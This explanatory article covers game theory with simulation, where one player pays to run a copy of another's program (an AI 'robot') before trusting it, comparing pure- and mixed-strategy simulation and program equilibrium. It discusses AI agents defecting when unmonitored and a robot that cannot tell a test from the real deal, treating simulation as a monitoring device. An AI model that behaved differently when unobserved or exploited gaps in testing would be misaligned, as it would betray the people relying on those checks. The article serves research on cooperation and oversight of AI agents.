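# Can one agent's ability to simulate another improve cooperation in games? Trust, coordination and privacy

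## The problem of trusting an agent whose behaviour can be predicted

In game theory, a simulation game is a two-player game in which one player can give up some of her payoff to find out what the other will do before she chooses her own move. Interest in such games comes from artificial intelligence. A person's next decision is hard to foresee, but a computer program does what its code determines, and anyone who has the code can read it or run a copy. If two parties fail to cooperate only because one cannot trust the other, simulating the other's program might make that trust possible. It might also do harm, because the player who simulates can exploit what she learns. Most of the theory comes from two papers. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) sets out the model, and *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*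 (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) changes its assumption about how much the simulation reveals.

### The trust game

Bob has an investment that needs $100,000 of Alice's money and will earn a profit of $40,000. He does not deal with her in person. He sends a robot, which here means any program that acts for him. Alice can Walk Out, and then nobody gains or loses anything, or she can Trust the robot with the money. The robot can Cooperate, which means returning the money with half the profit, or Defect and keep the $100,000. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's figure first, the results are these:

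| | Robot Cooperates | Robot Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice Walks Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The figures are payoffs, so they have to include everything a player cares about in the outcome. If Bob would feel guilty about stealing, or feared a lawsuit, his payoff for stealing would have to be less than 100.

A best response is an option that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. Alice's best response is to Trust a robot that Cooperates (20 instead of 0) and to Walk Out on one that Defects (0 instead of −100). If Alice Trusts, Bob's best response is to Defect, which gives him 100 instead of 20. If she Walks Out, the robot's choice doesn't affect his payoff. So Defect never gives Bob less than Cooperate, and it gives him much more when Alice Trusts.

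A player can use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. The robot could, for instance, Cooperate nine times in ten. If it Cooperates with probability p, Alice's expected payoff from Trust is 20p − 100(1 − p), or 120p − 100, which is above zero only if p is more than 5/6, about 83.3 per cent. The threshold is high because she stands to lose five times what she stands to gain.

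A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose Alice Trusts with some probability q greater than zero. A cooperating robot then earns Bob 20q on average and a defecting one earns him 100q, so his only best response is a robot that always Defects. But Alice's only best response to that robot is to Walk Out, which contradicts the assumption that she sometimes Trusts. She therefore always Walks Out in a Nash equilibrium. There are many such equilibria, all with a payoff of 0 for both players, because Bob's choice of robot doesn't affect his payoff once Alice Walks Out, and Walking Out is a best response for her at any p up to 5/6.

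Both players would prefer 20, 20, the outcome in the top left corner of the table. It is a strict Pareto improvement on the outcome they get, meaning that it gives every player strictly more. They can't reach it, even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Bob's opportunity to steal costs him $20,000, because Alice can see that he has it.

Language models also tend to defect in such games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on four games in which self-interest defeats cooperation, one of them a trust game with somewhat different payoffs. Nearly all the models defected nearly all the time, except GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The experimenters had told every model to maximise its own points, so the result shows how well models find the selfish equilibrium, not how they would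 act under kinder instructions. Still, an agent working for a client will often have similar instructions to maximise its own side's gains.

Tewolde and colleagues tested four well-known ways to encourage cooperation: playing the game repeatedly, publishing each player's record, handing the decision to a mediator, and signing contracts for side payments. Contracts raised the models' payoffs 80 per cent of the way from the level of general defection to that of general cooperation, while public records raised them only 23 to 32 per cent of the way, depending on how much history the record contained. But Alice and Bob may meet only once, with no record to consult and no third party whom both accept, in which case the remaining option is to examine the robot itself.

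### What Bob could do with a binding promise

Bob would like to give up the option of stealing, but to do so he needs a promise that he cannot break. Announcing that the robot will Cooperate achieves nothing, because Alice knows he would still prefer the $100,000 once she had handed it over.

Game theorists study such promises with the Stackelberg model, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds to it. The leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before moving (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). If Bob leads, he commits to Cooperate, because Alice then Trusts and he gets 20, whereas if he commits to Defect, she Walks Out and he gets 0. The outcome when Bob openly commits first and Alice then responds as well as she can is called a commitment equilibrium. Here it gives both of them strictly more than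 any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as any game that has this property when Bob can commit to a definite action.

Bob can do better still if he can commit to probabilities. If Alice knows that the robot will Cooperate with probability exactly 5/6, she expects 0 from either option. The usual convention is that she breaks the tie in Bob's favour and Trusts, since he could otherwise raise the probability slightly. Bob's expected payoff is then 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 100, or about 33.3. Alice now invests the money, but she is no better off than if she had not.

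This works only if the random draw stays hidden until Alice has moved. If Bob made the draw first and then openly committed to its result, Alice would Trust only the robots that were going to Cooperate, and Bob would average 16.7, less than the 20 he gets by always cooperating. Conitzer notes that, in games generally, a leader never gains by choosing at random which definite action to commit to, but may gain a lot by committing to the probabilities themselves. A simulation might let Alice see either the probabilities or the action.

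However, open commitment is a fragile remedy. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that in many standard games, including models of firms competing over quantities, a small cost of observing the leader's action makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it. The value of commitment returned when they replaced fully rational players with error-prone ones. This is somewhat reassuring in practice, but relying on players' errors is a poor basis for trusting a robot with $100,000.

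### Why a program is easier to predict than a person

Alice may be able to inspect Bob's robot in ways she cannot inspect Bob. She could read its source code and reason about what it will do, or she could run a copy in a closed test environment and watch. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that running a copy is quite ordinary for software, since people copy programs all the time. They add that an owner might publish the code willingly. For example, a charitable fund run by an AI system might do so because donors demand transparency, or because it hopes that outsiders will find the bugs.

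Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, list ways AI agents might differ from humans as players of games, the first being that they might condition their play on one another's source code. They also warn that current agents are built on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that their goals and behaviour remain opaque even to their makers. Having such an agent's code is therefore far from enough to know what it will do, and running a copy looks more promising than reading the code.

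Reading the code of a short, ordinary program is a fairly good way to predict what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the Python code of 239 strategies for a repeated game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 per cent of the programs when the class names were disguised, and for 84 per cent when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. So the models were following the logic, not just recognising famous strategies by their names. They did significantly worse on programs that make random choices. It is also easier to predict whether a program will cooperate with a partner that always cooperates than to predict what it will do with Alice's savings.

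Simulating the AI system costs Alice money. In the 2023 version of the story, she spends $7,000 on a programmer who tests it; in the later version, the analysis costs $2,000. The theory treats this cost as a fixed amount, c, which Alice pays each time she simulates. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a study of repeated games, also starts from the observation that monitoring AI agents can be very costly, and defines trust as reduced monitoring. By that definition, a person who always checks does not trust at all. The word has a looser meaning in the trust game, where Alice Trusts when she hands over the money, whether or not she has simulated the AI system first.

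### When every program can read every other

In an older literature, all players can inspect each other freely. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the others as text before it acts. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits any other program gets at most the payoff of mutual defection, so neither gains by switching. This is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. With a suitable punishment in place of defection, the same method can sustain any achievable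 payoffs that give each player at least as much as that player could secure if all the others were hostile.

The weak point is that the two texts must be identical. Two organisations that build their systems separately will write different code even if both want to cooperate, and one renamed variable is enough to make the programs defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the comparison with a simulation. The new program cooperates with some small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would act against it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until a program eventually cooperates without simulating, which takes a hundred programs on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation. A player does worse by defecting against this program than by cooperating. If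 mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection 1 and a successful betrayal 4, a player who always defects averages 1.03.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and this branching process may never stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that they can coordinate on how deep the simulations go. These programs can sustain nearly the whole range of outcomes that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues also proved that simulation-based programs cannot cover that range without shared random numbers.

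Alice's position is different because only she can simulate the other player, so there is no chain of simulations. She pays to simulate Bob's robot and may choose not to, and Bob never finds out which she did. The theory also assumes that the robot cannot tell a test from the real transaction. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to a game in which one player buys a commitment from the other, who does not know whether anyone is watching.

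This arrangement might not work. If Alice were sure that the robot would Cooperate, she would save her money and Trust it blindly, and if Bob were sure of that, he would send a robot that Defects. Results on costly observation suggest that the benefit of commitment could vanish altogether. However, the 2023 paper proves, under a mild condition on ties, that when simulation is cheap enough and reveals the robot's exact action, generalised trust games have an equilibrium in which both players do strictly better than they could without simulation. In the 2025 paper, Kovařík and colleagues let Alice learn only the probability of each of the robot's actions, and in the trust game above the whole gain disappears.

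## Adding simulation to a game and finding the new equilibria

Alice learns as much as possible from pure-strategy simulation. Even if Bob's robot is going to toss a coin, she finds out how it will land. Whether simulation is worth its cost depends on how often Bob sends a robot that Defects, which in turn depends on how often Alice simulates, so any solution of the game has to determine both frequencies together.

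### One extra row in the table

Kovařík and colleagues start from the base game, in which no one can simulate, and give Alice one more option, Simulate. They assume that once she has simulated the robot and knows its action, she always plays her best response to it, since she can do no better. In the trust game, she Trusts if the robot will Cooperate and Walks Out if it will Defect. Because this assumption fixes her reaction, simulation adds only one row to the table.

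The payoffs in the new row follow from those of the base game. Write u_A and u_B for Alice's and Bob's payoffs, and br(b) for Alice's best response to Bob's action b. Then:

u_A(Simulate, b) = u_A(br(b), b) − c

u_B(Simulate, b) = u_B(br(b), b)

Alice gets what her best response gives her, less the cost. Bob gets whatever that response gives him and pays nothing. At a cost of $2,000, or c = 2, the trust game becomes:

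| | Robot Cooperates | Robot Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice Walks Out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice Simulates | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

Bob has to choose his robot without knowing which row Alice has picked. He can randomise by sending a robot that makes a random draw, or by making the draw himself and sending a robot that always does the same thing. Under pure-strategy simulation the two are equivalent, because Alice sees either the final action or nothing, so only the overall probability of defection, d, matters.

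### Solving the trust game at a cost of $2,000

If Alice always simulated and Bob always cooperated, their payoffs would be 18 and 20, but Alice would switch to trusting Bob blindly to save the cost of simulation, and he would then steal. She also wouldn't pay to simulate a robot that always Defects. Both players must therefore randomise in any equilibrium with simulation.

A player will randomise between two options only if both give the same expected payoff, since otherwise they would do better to drop the worse one. Bob's probability of defecting must therefore make Alice indifferent between Trust and Simulate, and her probability of simulating must make him indifferent between the two robots, which gives two equations.

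Alice expects 20(1 − d) − 100d from Trust and 20(1 − d) − 2 from Simulate. These are equal when 100d = 2, or d = 0.02, so she will pay $2,000 to avoid losing $100,000 only if the chance of losing it is at least 2 per cent.

Let s be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose she otherwise Trusts. A cooperating robot earns Bob 20 whether or not she simulates. A defecting robot earns him 100 if she Trusts without simulating and nothing if she simulates, or 100(1 − s) on average. The two payoffs are equal when s = 0.8.

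In the simulation equilibrium, Bob's robot Defects 2 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates 80 per cent of the time and otherwise Trusts without simulating. Her expected payoff is 17.6 either way, which is better than the 0 she would get by Walking Out. Bob's expected payoff is 20, whereas without simulation both would get 0.

The robot returns the money with half the profit in 98 per cent of cases. In 1.6 per cent, Alice catches a robot that was going to steal, and loses only the $2,000. In the other 0.4 per cent, she Trusts without simulating and loses everything she put in. On average she ends up 2.4 short of the 20 she would get from an honest partner she never had to check. Simulation fees account for 1.6 of this, and thefts and abandoned deals for the other 0.8. Bob bears none of this loss, and averages exactly what he would get from a binding promise to Cooperate.

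Each player's probability depends on the other's payoffs. If stealing were worth 200 to Bob instead of 100, Alice would simulate 90 per cent of the time, but Bob would still Defect 2 per cent of the time, because his probability of defecting depends only on Alice's possible loss and the cost of simulation.

Bob earns 20 whichever robot he sends, so he has no reason to prefer Defecting exactly 2 per cent of the time, but at any other rate the players would have reason to change what they do. If he Defected less often, Alice would stop simulating, and he would want to Defect more. If he Defected more often, she would simulate every time, and he would want to stop Defecting. Bob doesn't have to choose at random, because the 2 per cent can instead represent Alice's doubt about what sort of person has sent the robot. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer,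 2014) argues that anyone who moves second in real life has at least a slight doubt about the first mover's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

### Why walking out is still an equilibrium

Even with the new row, Alice can still always Walk Out in equilibrium, provided that Bob's robot Cooperates rarely enough. If she always Walks Out, Bob has no reason to change his robot. Let p be the probability that the robot Cooperates. Simulate gives Alice 20p − 2, which is no better than the 0 she gets from Walking Out as long as p is at most 10 per cent. In the base game, she had no reason to stop Walking Out at any p up to 5/6, so simulation makes distrust harder to sustain.

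There are no other equilibria at this cost. If Alice mixed only Simulate and Walk Out, Bob's best reply would be to Cooperate every time, and she would then do better to Trust. If she mixed all three options, Trust would have to be worth 0 to her, the same as Walk Out, which requires d = 1/6. But at that rate Simulate is worth 14.7, so she would drop the other two. In equilibrium, then, either Alice gets 17.6 and Bob gets 20, or both get nothing.

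### What it is worth to know the robot's action

The value of information is the amount Alice would gain, before paying the cost, from knowing Bob's action instead of only its probability. To find it, take the payoff she would expect if she could choose her best response after seeing each action. Then subtract the best payoff she can expect from a single choice made without looking:

value of information = Σ P(b) · u_A(br(b), b) − max over a of Σ P(b) · u_A(a, b)

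Here P(b) is the probability that Bob's robot plays b, and both sums run over all of Bob's actions. In the trust game the values are:

| Probability that the robot Defects | Best payoff without looking | Payoff if she knew | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2% | 17.6 | 19.6 | 2 |
| 16.7% | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

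The information is worthless to Alice when the defection rate is 0% or 100%, because she already knows what the simulation will show. It is most valuable at a defection rate of one in six, where Trust and Walk Out give her the same expected payoff.

Alice's payoff from Simulate is her best payoff without simulating, plus the value of information, minus the simulation cost c. She should always simulate if the information is worth more than c, and never if it is worth less. She is willing to randomize only if the two are equal. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium of any simulation game where Alice simulates with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, Bob's strategy makes the value of information equal to c.

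At c = 2, two rows of the table satisfy this condition. At a defection rate of 2 per cent, Alice is indifferent between Trust and Simulate, which gives the simulation equilibrium. At 90 per cent, she is indifferent between Walk Out and Simulate. She can't simulate in equilibrium there, because Bob would respond by cooperating, but 90 per cent is the lowest defection rate at which walking out is stable. By the same reasoning, an equilibrium of the base game survives in the simulation game if and only if the value of information about Bob's strategy in it is at most c. If Bob plays one action with certainty, that value is zero, so the equilibrium survives at any simulation cost.

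This also explains why earlier research on costly observation reached discouraging conclusions about commitment. Morgan and Várdy (2005) describe the problem in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*. If the second mover can predict the first mover's action, they will not pay to see it, so the first mover has no reason to act as if observed. Várdy had studied a game of the same kind as pure-strategy simulation in a 2004 paper. By Morgan and Várdy's account, he found that commitment is worthless in every equilibrium without randomisation, but that randomisation restores its value when the cost of observation is low enough. Similarly, in the trust game, Alice keeps checking only because Bob occasionally cheats.

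This is impossible in some games. Morgan and Várdy analyse contests in which two rivals, such as lobbying groups, each choose how much effort to spend on winning a prize. Effort is continuous, and whatever the first mover expects of the rival, a single level of effort is best. The first mover therefore never randomises, so the second mover can predict the effort and never pays to observe it. As a result, even a tiny cost of observation destroys all the value of commitment. They contrast this with tournaments, where the second mover can pay to see the result of the first mover's effort. Luck affects the result, so it is worth seeing even when the effort is predictable, and commitment keeps its value if the cost of observation is small.

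The results on simulation concern games with a finite number of actions, so they do not automatically extend to games where Bob can fine-tune his behaviour. This limitation matters less for theft than for lobbying, because if Alice Trusts blindly, Bob would rather take everything than a moderate amount, so he chooses between two extremes.

### Finding a simulation equilibrium by hand

When simulation is cheap, every equilibrium in which Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't has the same structure, provided that ties between her best responses never affect Bob. The players mostly act as if Bob had committed to some action. Bob sometimes departs from it, and Alice simulates just often enough to keep him from doing so more. Kovařík and colleagues turn this into a procedure for small games:

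1. **Find a baseline.** For each of Bob's actions, find Alice's best response. If one response is best against several of his actions, keep only the action that gives him the most. Each pair that remains, an action a for Alice and an action b for Bob, is a possible baseline.
2. **Find Bob's most tempting deviation.** Look for an action d that gives Bob more than b when Alice plays a without looking, but less than b when she simulates. Let G be his gain in the one case and L his loss in the other. If there are several such actions, take the one with the highest ratio of G to L.
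3. **Find how often Alice simulates.** Bob is indifferent when (1 − s)G = sL, so s = G/(G + L).
4. **Find how often Bob deviates.** Let R be the amount Alice loses if she plays a against d instead of her best response to d. She is indifferent when Bob deviates with probability c/R.

Finally, check that neither player would do better with some action left out of the calculation.

In the trust game, the baseline is Trust and Cooperate. Defecting gains Bob 80 if Alice doesn't simulate him and loses him 20 if she does, so Alice simulates with probability s = 80/100. Alice loses 100 if she Trusts Bob and he Defects, so Bob Defects with probability 2/100. The other possible baseline, Walk Out and Defect, produces no new equilibrium, because if Alice simulated at all, Bob would always Cooperate.

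In the original version of the story, Kovařík and colleagues set the cost of simulation at $7,000. Each side gets 25 from cooperation, and Bob's company gets 150 by stealing. Compared with cooperating, the company gains 125 by stealing if Alice doesn't simulate and loses 25 if she does, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6. The company's AI Defects with probability 7/100, and the expected payoffs are 16.25 for Alice and 25 for the company.

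The ratio in step 2 matters because Alice must deter every kind of cheating with a single simulation rate. If she set it to deter a mild temptation, Bob would turn to a stronger one. The same method works, with gains and losses exchanged, when Bob gains from deviating only if Alice simulates and loses otherwise. If no two payoffs in the game are equal and the simulation cost is low, neither player mixes more than two options in any equilibrium. The procedure therefore finds every simulation equilibrium, and it runs quickly even in large games.

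Step 1 can have unwelcome results for Alice. Suppose Bob's robot could also Skim, returning her money with only $5,000 of the profit and keeping the other $35,000 for Bob. If Alice Trusts a robot that Skims, she gets 5 and Bob gets 35. Trust is now her best response to both Cooperate and Skim, and Bob gets more from Skim, so the baseline is Trust and Skim. Compared with Skim, Defect gains Bob 65 if Alice doesn't simulate and loses him 35 if she does. Alice therefore simulates 65 per cent of the time, and Bob still Defects 2 per cent of the time. Her expected payoff is only 2.9, while his is 35. Simulation still leaves both better off than walking out, but Alice no longer gets a fair share. She learns whether the robot will cheat her, but she can't use this to demand better terms.

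Alice could protect the even split by convincing Bob that she would refuse any robot that Skims. But getting 5 is better for her than no deal, so once she has simulated such a robot, she will accept it. Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice always plays her best response, which excludes threats she would not want to carry out, and they acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. A bank that tests thousands of robots might well refuse one bad bargain to protect its reputation, and it could then do better than Alice does in the model.

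### Why cheap simulation helps in every generalised trust game

The main positive theorem of the 2023 paper extends the trust game result to all generalised trust games, in which both players would gain if Bob could commit to a definite action. If c is low enough and ties don't cause problems, simulation adds an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium of the base game.

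The condition on ties is that whenever Alice has two equally good responses to an action of Bob's, they must also be equally good for Bob. The trust game would violate this condition if a cooperating robot returned Alice's money without any profit. After simulating the robot, she would get 0 whether she Trusted it or not, but Bob would get his $40,000 only if she did, so he could not tell how much his honesty was worth to him. The actual trust game has no such ties, and the probability of getting one would be zero if the payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range.

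The proof follows the procedure above and shows that it always works. In the simplest case, Bob has one best commitment, b, and Alice has one best response to it, a. Together these give both players more than any equilibrium of the base game, so the pair cannot be an equilibrium of that game, and one player must gain by switching. Alice is already playing her best response, so Bob must have some action d that gives him more than b when she plays a without simulating him.

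When Alice simulates Bob, she responds as she would if he had openly committed to his action. Since b is his best commitment, d then gives him a lower payoff than b. If she doesn't simulate, d gives him a higher payoff, so some probability of simulation between 0 and 1 makes him indifferent between the two.

Alice can also be indifferent about whether to simulate Bob, as long as a is not a best response to d, because she would then want to know when he was deviating. To show that it isn't, suppose it were. By the condition on ties, Bob would get the same from d whether or not Alice simulated him. Since d gives him more than b does when she doesn't simulate him, d would be a better commitment than b, which is impossible. Alice must therefore lose some amount R by playing a against d. If c is less than R, she is indifferent when Bob deviates with probability c/R.

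As the simulation cost c falls towards zero, Bob's rate of deviation also falls towards zero, and both players' payoffs approach those of open commitment. Open commitment gives each player strictly more than any equilibrium of the base game, so the simulation equilibrium is also better for both when c is low enough. Bob gets his full commitment payoff throughout, while Alice gets less than hers. How low the cost must be depends on the game. In the example with Skim, $5,000 is too high because Alice would rather Walk Out than pay it.

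Games with several best commitments or several best responses need more work. If Alice has at least one response that is best against all of Bob's best commitments, Kovařík and colleagues set up an auxiliary game in which Alice chooses among baseline responses and Bob chooses among deviations. Alice's payoff is the negative of what she would lose by not knowing about the deviation, and Bob's is the ratio of gain to loss. Any equilibrium of this auxiliary game gives mixtures that work in the simulation game.

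If Alice has no such response, the solution is quite different. Suppose Bob's robot can Cooperate through either of two banks, and the deal yields 20 each if Alice sends her money to the same bank. Otherwise the payment bounces and both get 0. Bob chooses each bank at random with probability 1/2 and never Defects. Without simulating, Alice would pick the right bank only half the time and get 10 on average. At c = 2 she gets 18 by simulating, so she does it every time, and Bob has no opportunity to cheat her. This is slightly better for her than the 17.6 of the original game. The value of information here is 10, well above the cost, because the rule about that value applies only where she sometimes doesn't simulate.

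### Whether the players will reach the better equilibrium

Kovařík and colleagues judge simulation by whether it introduces a Pareto-improving equilibrium. For every simulation cost below some positive level, the simulation game must have an equilibrium that gives both players strictly more than any equilibrium of the base game. The trust game passes this test under pure-strategy simulation. The test is demanding in one respect, because a game fails if simulation only helps the players find a good equilibrium that already existed without it.

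In another respect the test is lenient, because it shows only that a better equilibrium exists, not that anyone will play it. In the trust game, Alice can keep walking out and Bob can keep sending dishonest robots, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. Kovařík and colleagues add that simulation may introduce new equilibria that are worse than some or all of the old ones, and they largely set aside the question of which equilibrium the players will reach.

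Research on similar games gives mixed results. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in Morgan and Várdy's 2004 laboratory experiments on Stackelberg games with a cost of observation, commitment kept its value when the cost was low and lost it when the cost was high. This is encouraging for cases when simulation has a low cost. For related games in which the follower sees the leader's move with some noise, they cite two opposing theoretical results. Van Damme and Hurkens found that plausible theories of equilibrium selection pick the equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment, while Oechssler and Schlag found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they examined lead to the one that destroys it. The second result is more worrying for AI agents that adjust their behaviour by trial and error. However, in the standard example of two competing firms, the leader's commitment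 hurts the follower, whereas Alice and Bob would both prefer the simulation equilibrium. If they can talk beforehand, neither has a reason to argue for the other equilibrium.

If they can't talk, the outcome depends largely on how Alice experiments. Suppose she has always walked out but now occasionally tries something else. Bob's robots earn money only when she does. A robot that Cooperates earns 20 whether she Simulates or Trusts blindly, while one that Defects earns 100 when she Trusts blindly and nothing when she Simulates. Robots that Cooperate therefore earn him more only if she Simulates more than four times as often as she Trusts blindly. If she does, and he responds by making more than 10 per cent of his robots Cooperate, simulating becomes better for her than walking out, and they leave the old equilibrium. But if she experiments mainly by trusting blindly, Bob does better to keep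 sending robots that Defect, and she will soon go back to walking out.

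## What the simulation reveals: the exact action or only the probabilities

Alice and Bob reach payoffs of 17.6 and 20 only because Alice can see how the robot's random draw will come out. Kovařík and colleagues stated this assumption in 2023 and said that whether it makes sense depends on the setting. It fails, for example, if the robot gets its random numbers from a physical device, because a copy of the program on Alice's computer would draw different numbers. She might then learn that the robot steals in one deal out of a hundred, but not whether it will steal in hers. In their 2025 paper, Kovařík and colleagues call this mixed-strategy simulation. Alice pays c, learns the probability of each of the robot's actions, and plays her best response to them. The name describes what she learns, and she can apply either kind of simulation to any robot.

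### Rock-paper-scissors with one robot or three

Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot, and the loser pays the winner 1. Bob could send Uniform-bot, which plays each move with probability 1/3. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice learns which move the robot is about to play, so she can win every time. If it is about to play Rock, for example, she plays Paper. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only that each move has a probability of 1/3, which doesn't help her.

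Bob could also build three simpler robots, Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, and roll a die to decide which one to send. If Alice can't simulate, this makes no difference to her. But each of these robots has only one possible action, so anyone who knows its probabilities also knows its action. Alice's average payoffs are:

| What Bob does | Alice doesn't simulate | Pure-strategy simulation | Mixed-strategy simulation |
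|---|---|---|---|
| Sends Uniform-bot | 0 | 1 − c | −c |
| Sends one of the three fixed robots at random | 0 | 1 − c | 1 − c |

Alice simulates the robot Bob sends, not Bob himself. If Bob rolls the die before sending the robot, she can see the result in the robot. Mixed-strategy simulation hides the result only if the robot makes the random draw itself.

Under mixed-strategy simulation, a full description of Bob's strategy therefore has to give the probability that he sends each robot, as well as the probability that each robot plays each action. Kovařík and colleagues call such a distribution over robots a meta-strategy. For example, Bob might send Rock-bot 70 per cent of the time and Uniform-bot 30 per cent. The overall probability of Rock is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 80 per cent, but always sending a single robot that plays Rock 80 per cent of the time would be a different meta-strategy.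 Under pure-strategy simulation, Bob's choice among robots can be combined with each robot's own randomness, because only the overall probability of each action matters.

When Bob sends a mixture of robots, Alice doesn't always gain from learning which one she faces. Against this 70–30 mixture, she can play Paper without simulating and average 0.7. If she simulates, she beats Rock-bot and breaks even on average with Uniform-bot, so she again averages 0.7, minus the cost of simulating. The information doesn't help because Paper is a best response to both robots. If Bob replaced Uniform-bot with Paper-bot, she would still average 0.7 without simulating, but she would win every time if she simulated, so the information would be worth 0.3.

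In general, suppose a robot plays each action b with probability σ(b). Alice's payoff from simulating it is:

pure-strategy simulation: Σ σ(b) · [max over a of u_A(a, b)] − c

mixed-strategy simulation: [max over a of Σ σ(b) · u_A(a, b)] − c

With pure-strategy simulation, the simulating player can choose a different response to each action, but with mixed-strategy simulation she has to choose one response to the whole distribution. Against a robot in the trust game that Cooperates with probability 5/6, she gets 16.7 on average before the simulation cost with pure-strategy simulation, and 0 with mixed-strategy simulation.

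So Alice does at least as well against any given robot with pure-strategy simulation as with mixed-strategy simulation. But Bob chooses his robots knowing which kind of simulation she has, so this doesn't show which kind is better for either of them.

### How Bob spoils the trust game

Suppose Bob is about to send a robot that always Cooperates, and Alice can use mixed-strategy simulation at a cost of $2,000. He might wonder what would happen if the robot Cooperated only 99 per cent of the time. If Alice simulates it, she will see a 1 per cent chance of theft, but Trust is still worth 18.8 to her and Walk Out is worth nothing, so she will Trust. Bob's average payoff rises from 20 to 20.8. The same reasoning then applies to 98 per cent, and so on down:

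| Robot's cooperation rate | What Alice does after simulating | Alice's payoff, less the cost | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Trusts | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | Trusts | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | Trusts | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | Trusts (tie) | −2 | 33.3 |
| 83% | Walks Out | −2 | 0 |

Alice has already spent her $2,000 by the time she decides whether to Trust, and she can't get it back by walking out. She will therefore accept any robot from which she expects to gain something, however little. This lets Bob go below 85 per cent, the probability at which she just recovers the $2,000. He can go down to 100/120, or 83.3 per cent, where she expects exactly 0 from either option and, by assumption, breaks the tie in his favour.

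Alice can foresee this. If she ever simulates, Bob never sends a robot with a cooperation rate above 83.3 per cent, because he would earn less from it than from the 83.3 per cent robot, both when she simulates and when she Trusts without looking. Her best response to any robot he might send is then worth 0, so simulating leaves her with a loss of 2, and she would do better to Walk Out without looking. She therefore never simulates in equilibrium, and the game reduces to the base game, where she always Walks Out and both get 0.

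Making simulation cheaper doesn't help. The same argument works if it costs Alice one dollar, because Bob leaves her nothing to pay it with. If simulation were free, there would be an equilibrium in which she simulated, but Bob would get 33.3 and she would still get 0.

Under pure-strategy simulation, Bob can't gain by lowering the cooperation rate in this way. If he sends the 83.3 per cent robot, Alice catches it whenever it is about to steal, so he averages 16.7 when she simulates and 33.3 when she Trusts without simulating. She simulates 80 per cent of the time, so his overall average is 20, the same as from an honest robot. Bob's ability to hide the draw therefore costs him $20,000 and Alice $17,600.

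A small probability of theft works like the Skim option, with which Bob returned Alice's money but kept most of the profit. In that example he had to leave her $5,000, because Skim was a single action with fixed payoffs. With probabilities he can take her whole gain. Conitzer gives a standard example in which a leader who can commit to probabilities does much the same. If she commits to one action, she gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If she puts just over half the probability on that action and the rest on another, her payoff rises to almost 2.5 and the follower's falls to about 0.5. The follower sees the commitment for free and has to accept it, whereas Alice can refuse to pay for the simulation, and then Bob gets nothing either.

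The failure is consistent with the 2023 theorem that simulation helps in every generalised trust game if its cost is low enough. Mixed-strategy simulation is equivalent to pure-strategy simulation in a larger game, where each probability distribution over Bob's original actions is a separate action. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only games with finitely many actions, and the larger game has infinitely many. More basically, the larger game isn't a generalised trust game, because Bob's best commitment would have to make both players strictly better off. His best commitment is the 83.3 per cent robot, which gives Alice 0, the same as walking out.

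### Threats and rules that would restore the gain

The argument depends on Alice accepting any robot that is worth accepting once she has simulated it. If she could commit to refusing every robot with any chance of stealing, and Bob knew this, he would have no reason to choose a 99 per cent robot, since she would refuse it whenever she simulated. He would choose between robots that always Cooperate and robots that always Defect, and the old equilibrium would return, with its payoffs of 17.6 and 20. But refusing a 99 per cent robot means giving up an expected $18,800, which Alice won't do if she is making only a single deal.

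A rule against random draws would have the same effect. If Bob could send only robots with one definite action, Alice would learn that action from either kind of simulation. Bob has no reason to follow this rule voluntarily, because whenever Alice simulates, he earns more from a robot that sometimes steals. Someone else, perhaps the platform hosting the deal, would have to enforce it. The rule would also have to cover anything the robot could use in place of a random draw, such as the exact time Alice's payment arrives.

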